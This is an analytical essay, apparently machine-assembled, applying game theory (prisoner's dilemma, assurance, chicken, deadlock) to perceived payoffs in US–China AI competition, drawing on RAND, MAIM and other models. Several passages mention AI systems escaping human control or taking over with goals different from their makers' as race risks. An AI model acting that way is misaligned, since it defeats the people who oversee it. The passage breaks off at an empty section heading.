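# Perceived payoffs in AI competition: what US, Chinese and European officials believe

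## Four games that AI competition could be

Governments that want to lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can develop it as fast as possible or accept limits on it, and the result of either choice depends on what their rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interdependent choices, offers several standard models of this kind of contest, which scholars of international relations have long used to study arms races, trade wars and crises. The main contestants in AI are the United States and China, while European governments worry about depending on both. Which model fits depends on each government's payoffs, meaning how it ranks the possible outcomes. Officials base their decisions on which game they believe they are playing, and they may be wrong.

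American officials agree that their country must win, but they mean different things by winning. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in July 2025 that "America has to win the AI race" at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). Much of what he described was an export drive to get other countries to build on American chips, clouds, models and applications, so that their public services do not come to run on an adversary's technology. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum implied higher stakes when he said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs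 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, suggested what those stakes might be in press coverage that Senator Banks's office (2026) posted in June. He argued that even a six-day lead matters, because a country can use those days to find and plug security holes with its new model, and a rival six days ahead would have that time instead.

An official who fears losing customers and one who fears a cyberattack may both call for speed, but disagree about whether a mutual slowdown would be welcome or how bad it would be to slow down alone. So we need to know how American, Chinese and European officials rank the possible outcomes of AI competition, and how they think their rivals rank them.

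### Two choices, four outcomes

The smallest useful model has two governments, A and B, with two choices each. To race is to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. To restrain is to accept limits on it. Each government chooses without seeing the other's choice, so there are four possible outcomes, and game theorists use a letter for what one government gets from each:

- T, the temptation: it races while the rival restrains.
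- R, the reward: both restrain.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it restrains while the rival races.

In each table, the first number is A's rank for an outcome and the second is B's, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst. The ranks show only the order of preference, so the difference between 2 and 1 could be a lost export contract or a lost war.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither government would gain by switching alone. You can find one by holding B's choice fixed and seeing which choice gives A the higher number, then doing the same for B.

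### The four games

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985), a standard essay in international relations, retells the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name. The police can convict two suspects of a minor crime but need a confession for the major one. If both keep silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. From best to worst, each suspect's outcomes are informing alone (T), mutual silence (R), mutual informing (P) and keeping silent alone (S).

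| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the best choice whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both race and get their third-best outcome, although mutual restraint would have given each its second-best. Within a country, the state can prevent this outcome by force. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence, which every citizen would rather leave others to fund, so the state taxes them. Governments have no such authority above them, and Oye's essay starts from this fact.

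Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use the same ranks and illustrate them with the Cold War, when each superpower kept building weapons because it could not be sure that the other had stopped. This common example is slightly off, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a government that was sure of its rival's restraint would still race, to collect T. Doubt about the rival is the reason to race in a different game.

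Assurance is also known as the stag hunt. Hunters surround a stag. If they all keep their places, they all eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, the deserter eats lightly and the others go hungry. From best to worst, a player's outcomes are mutual cooperation (R), defecting while others cooperate (T), mutual defection (P) and cooperating while others defect (S).

| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
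|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 (equilibrium) | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

In this game, each government's best choice is to copy the other. There are two equilibria, one in which both restrain themselves and one in which both race. Both governments like mutual restraint best, but they can still get stuck racing. A government that expects its rival to race does best to race too, which confirms the rival's fear. Neither wants to cheat, so the only obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust.

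In chicken, two drivers speed toward each other down the middle of a road. A driver who swerves alone looks like a coward, but if neither swerves, they crash. The ranking is T, R, S, P, so a mutual race is the worst outcome for both, worse than giving way.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (equilibrium) |
| A races | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 |

A's best choice is now the opposite of B's. In each equilibrium one government races and the other yields, and the two disagree about which it should be. Each therefore has a reason to look as if it will never yield, but if both do this they may both race, which is the worst outcome for each. An official would see AI this way if they thought unrestrained competition would probably end in catastrophe, while second place would be painful but survivable.

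Deadlock has no story attached to it. The ranking is T, P, R, S.

| Deadlock | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 (equilibrium) |

In deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. But in deadlock both prefer this outcome to mutual restraint, so they have no reason to negotiate limits. Oye's example is a Soviet Union and a United States that both prefer arms racing to arms control.

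Assurance and chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random with particular odds. Those odds depend on the size of the payoffs, not only their order. Size also matters in these two games when a government is unsure of its rival, because it has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Oye's claim that only the order of the outcomes matters when governments play a game once is right for the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, where racing is the better choice however likely the rival is to race, but not for assurance and chicken.

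### Three comparisons that fix the game

An analyst needs only three comparisons, not the whole ranking, to tell which game an official has in mind.

| Game | Rival restrains: race or restrain? (T against R) | Rival races: race or restrain? (P against S) | Both restrain or both race? (R against P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | Race | Both restrain |
| Assurance game | Restrain | Race | Both restrain |
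| Chicken | Race | Restrain | Both restrain |
| Deadlock | Race | Race | Both race |

Comparing T with R shows whether a government would exploit a rival that held back. If it would, promises mean little unless they can be enforced. Comparing P with S shows how much a government fears being left behind, and comparing R with P shows whether the two sides have anything to agree on.

Each of the other three games differs from the prisoner's dilemma in exactly one answer. Suppose an official believes that America should race whatever China does, but that both countries would be better off slowing down together. That is a prisoner's dilemma. If the official then decides that a lead over a restrained China would not be worth the danger of building the technology at all, T falls below R and the game becomes assurance. If the official instead decides that a mutual race would be worse than coming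 second, P falls below S and the game becomes chicken. If the official decides that a mutual slowdown would deprive both countries of benefits, R falls below P and the game becomes deadlock. These are all small changes of mind, and an official could make any of them and still say "we must win".

Three comparisons with two possible answers each allow eight combinations, and the table holds four. Three of the others contradict themselves if we assume that a government always prefers its rival to show restraint, whatever it does itself, and so ranks T above P and R above S. For example, a government cannot prefer mutual restraint to racing alone and also prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, because R would then rank above T, T above P, and P above R. In the one remaining combination, a government prefers restraint whatever its rival does. Oye calls a contest between two such governments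 harmony, and it needs no diplomacy.

The assumption is reasonable for most officials but open to doubt. R. David Edelman, chief cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, said in the Brookings podcast that some American companies quietly run Chinese models because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. A government whose firms relied on a rival's cheap models might be happy for that rival to keep racing.

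The two governments need not be playing the same game. If A has the assurance ranking and B has the prisoner's dilemma ranking, B races regardless and A's best reply is to race too. For A, the resulting mutual race is better only than restraining alone. If A has the assurance ranking and B the chicken ranking, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because A wants to match B while B wants to do the opposite of A. Each side's beliefs about the other's ranking also matter, since a government that misjudges its rival can race against one that would gladly have stopped.

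### Why "race" names none of these games

The word "race" describes what two governments are doing, but not what they would prefer to do. A mutual race is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock, and one of two in assurance. It can also happen in chicken, if each side bets that the other will back down. So two countries pouring money into AI could be playing any of the four games.

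Analysts tend to use the prisoner's dilemma anyway. Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), argued that this game and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Oye turned the warning into practical advice that an observer who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why two sides failed to realise a common interest. Deadlock is a sound first guess, but it needs checking, because a mutual race looks the same in deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma, and only comparing R with P distinguishes them.

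Official remarks often give only part of a payoff ranking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Taken as a ranking, the remark puts S last. S is last in every game except chicken, so the remark counts against chicken but does not help to choose among the other three. The familiar argument that America cannot slow down because China would not has the same limit. It compares only P with S, and it would hold equally for a government that wanted a joint halt and one that would refuse it.

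The word also implies a finish line. The Trump administration's July 2025 Action Plan compared the contest to the space race, but an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the Moon landing was a clear end point and that AI has none. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that even superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) would give its first owner a lasting monopoly, since Chinese labs would probably follow closely behind. Without a finish line, T is less appealing and S less frightening, though how much less depends on what a rival could do with a few months' head start.

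Officials who do say what winning means give different answers. The White House website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's standards. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said "the metric is market share". He suggested counting the tokens, or small units of text, that each country's systems process, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). In Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), the experts and executives who promote the idea of a race talk about research breakthroughs, standards, and being first to AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. In a contest for customers, both sides lose sales if they slow down together and may gain little in return, which is close to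 deadlock. In a contest for superintelligence, both the prize and the danger can be enormous, and analysts' models of the AI race show how a government's beliefs about the two change which game it is in.

Edelman suspects that the word "race" often adds nothing to the analysis. In this account, talk of a race in the United States is largely an after-the-fact justification for policies that officials wanted for other reasons. In China, Edelman sees the idea as more deeply built into politics and the economy.

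### Who competes, and over what, in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its data and reports, that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as the American company Nvidia. The gap between the two countries' models is much narrower. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

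The United States and China have somewhat different goals in AI. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said on a podcast that American labs are intensely focused on reaching AGI and are racing one another. He told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and instead want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and government services. If Chan is right, Beijing would lose less than Washington from a limit on the most powerful models and more from a limit on everyday uses. Officials on both sides also care about who supplies AI to the rest of the world. In November 2026, two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to back cheap American models, warning that China's growing dominance threatens US economic security, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

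Edelman heard great anxiety at the Munich Security Conference that American firms might one day cut off, or Washington might restrict, systems that European companies depend on. European governments hesitate to rely on Chinese technology instead, so their fear of being left behind is partly a fear of having to choose a supplier.

### What two players and two choices leave out

The model treats each country as one decision-maker, but private companies own most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that chose restraint would have to impose it on firms that have their own payoffs and argue publicly about what the government should want. Anthropic, in *2028* (2026), called it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the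 Chinese Communist Party. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called selling American chips to China self-defeating because they help improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that such sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Both men want America ahead, but they disagree about whether chip sales speed China up or hold it back.

Oye argues that cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. In AI, if the United States and China both held back, another country or a company based elsewhere could carry on, which would make mutual restraint worth less to both of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* links the many-player form of that game to the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until nothing remains. Other countries also affect the contest without building advanced AI themselves.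 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch AI reads the difference as consistent with smuggled chips.

Restraint also comes in degrees. In mid-2026 Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share advanced models voluntarily before release, less than two weeks after postponing a similar order for fear of hurting America's lead. The order could be read as a small step toward restraint or as continued racing with slightly more procedure. Export controls are even harder to classify, because a government that withholds chips slows its rival without slowing itself. Kratsios defended keeping the most powerful chips out of China just after the administration let Nvidia sell a weaker one there. A table with only two rows, one for restraint and one for racing, can't represent that policy.

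Finally, governments choose repeatedly, and can adjust to what they saw the rival do last time. Oye gives this a good deal of weight, arguing that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma a government may hold back today because it expects the rival to respond to racing by racing tomorrow. But a government can respond only to what it can see, and smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

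## Which beliefs decide the game

Analysts who apply game theory to AI arrive at different games because they put different assumptions into similar models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, finds a prisoner's dilemma if the prize for winning outweighs the danger of haste and an assurance game if it does not. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) finds an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Other analysts find chicken, or something close to deadlock. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom and other estimates. Officials who have never seen such a model still hold views on most of the quantities in it, and those views determine which game they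 perceive.

### The prize against the danger

In the RAND model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to reducing risk. These are the choices to restrain and to race. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It gets A, and the other gets B, the value of adopting AGI that a rival developed first. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the restrained country's chance drops to x. If either of them races, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers. The four payoffs are:

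- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the gain from racing alone, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If this gain exceeds c, a country does better by racing against a restrained rival, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, the country does better by restraining too, and the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, here with the assurance ranking.

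They give no numbers, so suppose that being first is worth 100 (A), being second is worth 20 (B), and racing alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points (x). The expected gain from racing alone is then 25% of 80, or 20.

| Outcome | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | 70 | 50 |
| Both restrain (R) | 60 | 60 |
| Both race (P) | 50 | 30 |
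| Restrain alone (S) | 30 | 10 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The switch happens when the cost is 20. Two officials could therefore agree on how dangerous AGI is and still perceive different games, because one expects a much larger prize. P is 20 higher than S in both columns, so a country that expects its rival to race will also race, however great the danger.

Governments can change pace, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in rounds until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary progress: C for each if both restrain, and F for a country that races alone. If each country has to settle on one pace for the whole contest, mutual restraint is stable when

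(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the square bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn 10 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is only 10%, about 1.1 more is enough. Believing that AGI is far away can therefore make restraint easier, but only for an official who also thinks that caution brings higher returns in the meantime. If racing brings higher returns in the meantime, for example because the newest models win the most customers, a long wait makes restraint harder.

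The model also assumes that both countries see the prize and the danger the same way. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions to future work, although such differences are normal in international politics.

### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman accept the two assumptions behind the usual case for racing but argue that they favor restraint. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would expect to lose its deterrent and might attack the project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people running it would have enough power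 to overthrow a democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing while the rival holds back is worse for a state than mutual restraint, which puts T below R.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's payoff comes first here. The original table reverses the numbers in the two mixed cells, which fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.

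These numbers give a trust threshold, the lowest probability that the rival will hold back at which holding back is the better choice. The threshold is (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]. For this table it is 1/9, so a government should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will. For the RAND model with a cost of 30, it is 67%. Katzke and Futerman note that the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race, and infer that inspections to confirm a rival's restraint could work even if they were far from perfect.

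That inference depends heavily on the 10 in the table. An example from the same paper gives a very different threshold. In the example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 90% chance of keeping it under control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, and it considers both equally disastrous. Going ahead carries a 10% risk of disaster and stopping carries a 20% risk, so a government that cares only about survival goes ahead. This is still an assurance game, because the government would stop if it were certain of China's restraint, but the trust threshold is 90%. If it saw a 30% chance of losing control, 80% confidence in China would be enough for it to stop. An official can therefore sincerely want mutual restraint and still race against a rival who will probably hold back.

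In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to supporters of racing, then change one payoff at a time.

| Argument | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing brings catastrophic risks | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
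| Cooperation can limit the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

They intend only the order of the numbers to matter. The risks behind the first change include a takeover by AI whose goals differ from its makers', misuse of AI by whoever controls it, and preventive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race makes these risks harder to reduce. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, and a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. These arguments lower P but don't change the game. Lowering T as well would have been natural, since a country that races alone runs most of the same risks.

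The second change has a larger effect. Supporters of racing expect the first country with AGI to dominate all others, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that domination would require a long lead, which would be hard to get. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. AI companies' security is at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced state attackers, so a rival could steal the leading model. A rival that believed it was falling behind could also sabotage the leader. Rapid self-improvement by AI might still create a long lead, but it would also raise the risk that no human controlled the resulting AI.

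The last change, raising R from 3 to 5, is the easiest to dispute. It assumes that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks, which an official who distrusts agreements would deny. That official would stop at the third row, where a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back but still loses badly by holding back if its rival races. With those payoffs, any doubt that the rival will hold back is a reason to race.

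### When greater danger does not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that when a race is already under way, a country that thinks AI more dangerous need not be more careful. In Tan's model, each side decides when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it. A country would suffer the catastrophe whether it deployed first or waited and let its rival cause it, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two options, leaving only the fear of coming second. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

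The RAND model has a similar feature, since c cancels out when we subtract S from P. Tan attributes the different conclusions to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider a moment when the rival might still hold back, whereas Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. An official could accept both analyses, supporting a joint halt because of the danger but refusing to stop alone.

Competition among firms can have the same effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A government that sees many possible developers has less reason to think its restraint, or an agreement with one rival, would prevent a disaster.

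The cancellation holds only if one racer is enough to bring the full danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the danger comes from whichever system wins. In its model, a state can race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system safe. A state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely, so pausing reduces the danger even when the rival races. The model measures the harm from losing control relative to the value of a safe win. It also includes the winner's advantage, one state's lead over the other and how uncertain the technology is.

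For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty, the formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if the other does, which is an assurance game. Above 8.9, each will pause whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed then gives less of an advantage. Doubting that superintelligence is within reach therefore gives an official a reason to pause as well as a reason not to worry.

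A lead changes the game. Suppose that one state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same pace, and that losing control of AI would do as much harm as two safe wins would do good. The leader then prefers to pause even if its rival races, since it would probably win anyway. The laggard prefers to race, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. If the two states were level, the same harm from losing control would put them in an assurance game.

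The model assumes that pausing removes the danger completely, which favours a pause. The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. They believe perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite open letters, polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration published its plan for winning the race.

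### Falling behind in an experiment

These models assume that players calculate, but real people may not. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people played online in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, or half that in a tie.

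Each round also paid 2.4 for Unsafe play against a Safe opponent, 2 to each player if both were Unsafe, 1 to each if both were Safe, and 0.6 for Safe play against an Unsafe opponent. Unsafe play was faster, but a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their own earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

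The payoffs for a single round rank T, P, R, S, which is deadlock. The prize and the risk change the ranking for the race as a whole. The following figures assume that each player makes the same choice in all nine rounds. With a maximum risk of 10%, mutual Unsafe play is worth about 61 to each player and mutual Safe play 59, so the race is still narrowly a deadlock. With a maximum of 60%, racing alone is worth about 49, less than the 59 from mutual safety, so the race is an assurance game. It is also an assurance game at 90%, where racing alone is worth only about 12.

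Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Both groups faced the same ordering of payoffs, which may be part of the explanation.

In analyses not planned in advance, the opponent's last move mattered most. Among players who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

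Players should copy their opponent in an assurance game, but copying is also a common strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this behaviour does not show which game the players thought they were in. The experiment is weak evidence about officials facing a shared danger, because the players were online volunteers, 44% of them from South Africa, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It does give some support to the idea that people race in response to a rival doing so, even when they have no particular taste for risk.

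### How sabotage could make it chicken

No values of the RAND variables produce the chicken ranking. The temptation to race against a restrained rival and the penalty for showing restraint against a racing one both depend on (0.5 − x)(A − B). Any country with a reason to race against a restrained rival therefore also has a reason to race against a racing one. The study's appendix includes a looser kind of chicken, in which each country prefers to do the opposite of the other, but describes it as unrealistic for AGI.

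The result changes if two racers are more dangerous than one, an extension that Abraham and colleagues suggest but do not work out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a race by one country or both costs each of them 10. If a race by both instead costs each of them 45, P falls from 50 to 15, while T stays at 70, R at 60 and S at 30. A mutual race is then the worst outcome, so the game is chicken.

Sabotage and preventive attack are the most concrete reasons to think a mutual race could be so much worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical damage to data centres.

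If both countries race and one gets close to superintelligence, the other can accept second place or attack. If it attacks, the leader can accept the damage or retaliate, and both have nuclear weapons. If neither is willing to back down, the race ends in war, so each tries to persuade the other that it will hold firm, as drivers do in a game of chicken. The comparison holds only if coming second is more bearable than war. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst things that can happen to a state, on a level with human extinction, and an official who agrees with them has no reason to back down.

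In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the opposite possibility, that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, but they leave it out of their payoffs. Including it could have lowered P below S and turned their second matrix into chicken.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will have a different effect. If sabotage reliably stopped any country that tried to pull ahead, racing alone would gain nothing, and T would fall below R. The threat would then help produce an assurance game, or even make restraint the better choice in every case. Which game results depends on whether an official expects the threat to deter a race or to turn one into a war.

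*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches a less hopeful conclusion. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would get the highest economic growth by cooperating, yet the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the competition worse, which is a reason not to rely on repetition to produce restraint. Cooperation becomes possible in the model only after Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, of AI that does not follow human intentions and of the technology's spread.

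Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will make large data centres less necessary, so attacks on them could delay progress but not stop it. They also worry that stronger defences against hacking would leave missiles as the only means of attack.

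Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to expect no preventive war. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme, and it's hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States ran that risk in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government would be more likely to run it again if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. On this account, officials might not see the game as chicken until quite late, after years of seeing it as something else.

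### Four beliefs to listen for

The models point to four beliefs that decide the perceived game. Each one mainly affects one of the three comparisons between payoffs.

| Belief | Comparison it mainly moves | Effect of a stronger belief |
|---|---|---|
| A lone winner would get a large and lasting prize | T against R | Race against a restrained rival |
| Hasty development could harm its own builder | T against R | Restrain if the rival does |
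| Coming second would be very costly | P against S | Race against a racing rival |
| Slowing down would forfeit large benefits | R against P | Prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint |

The expected gain from winning raises T, the payoff from racing while the other side holds back, and the expected danger of haste lowers it. The balance between the two determines whether an official sees a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. An official who expects the first country with AGI to write the rules for everyone else will put T higher. One who expects others to catch up within months, or who thinks a country could lose control of its own system, will put it lower. The danger of haste also lowers P, the payoff when both sides race, which makes a joint slowdown more attractive. If the rival is racing anyway, the danger affects the choice only if a second racer would add to it, or if a careful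 country could still win with a safer system.

The worse it is to come second, the lower S is. In a contest for market share, second place might mean lower exports, while in a contest for military supremacy it could mean the loss of independence. Officials who talk about losing independence will almost never see the game as chicken, however much they fear a mutual race. Few politicians would say in public that their country could live with second place, so the lack of such statements is only weak evidence that nobody believes it.

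Several of the models leave out the benefits lost by slowing down. In the RAND model, R minus P equals c, so a deadlock would require c to be negative, meaning that acceleration made the world safer or better. Abraham and colleagues call this implausible. But in their model the baseline path leads to the same AGI, with the same value, and they count no loss from waiting for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the reasons supporters of speed give for counting one. AGI could cure diseases and increase economic growth, and safety researchers may need more capable systems to learn how to control them. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI development could even improve strategic stability. An official persuaded by these arguments could see the contest as a deadlock.

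Officials' statements about the dangers of AI are the hardest evidence to classify, because it matters whose AI the speaker fears. An American official who fears that an American system could escape control has a reason to want both countries to slow down. If the same official fears only what a careless or hostile China would do with AGI, that danger is one of the harms of coming second and therefore a reason to race.

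## What a side wants and what it thinks its rival wants

A perceived game consists of an official's own ranking of the four outcomes and the attributed ranking, which is the ranking the official believes the rival holds. The official's beliefs about the prize and the danger determine only the first. Evidence about one ranking reveals little about the other. For example, an official who declares that China will never slow down has described only an attributed ranking.

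### How much trust is enough

Take a government with the assurance ranking, and call q the probability, in its own estimate, that its rival will restrain. If the government restrains, it gets R with probability q and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability q and P otherwise. Restraint is the better choice when

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P,

which rearranges to

q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S).

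On the left is the loss from racing against a rival that held back, multiplied by the chance of facing such a rival. On the right is the loss from holding back against a rival that raced, multiplied by the chance of that. Solving for q gives the formula for the trust threshold used earlier:

q > (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Suppose the ranks 4, 3, 2 and 1 measure how much each outcome is worth. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 1), or one half, so the government restrains itself if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If S falls from 1 to −5, as it might for an official who believes that in second place the country would lose its independence and not just some exports, the threshold rises to 7 / (1 + 7), or seven eighths. A government that is 80% sure its rival will show restraint now expects a payoff of 2.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it races.

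This is still an assurance game, as in Katzke and Futerman's example of a 90% threshold, but an observer would see the same conduct as in a prisoner's dilemma. The observer could tell the two apart only if someone removed the remaining doubt, because this government would then stop.

Two governments could both be willing to stop, each be 80% sure that the other is willing too, and still race. Neither would have misjudged the other badly, but each has so much to lose that being 80% sure is not enough to make it stop.

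The estimate q also combines two doubts. The rival may not want mutual restraint, or it may want restraint but race because it doubts the first government. If an official sees a 95% chance that the rival is willing, and a 90% chance that a willing rival would feel safe enough to stop, the chance of restraint is about 86%, just short of seven eighths. So an official has to estimate both what the rival wants and what it thinks of the official's own country.

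### The perceptual dilemma

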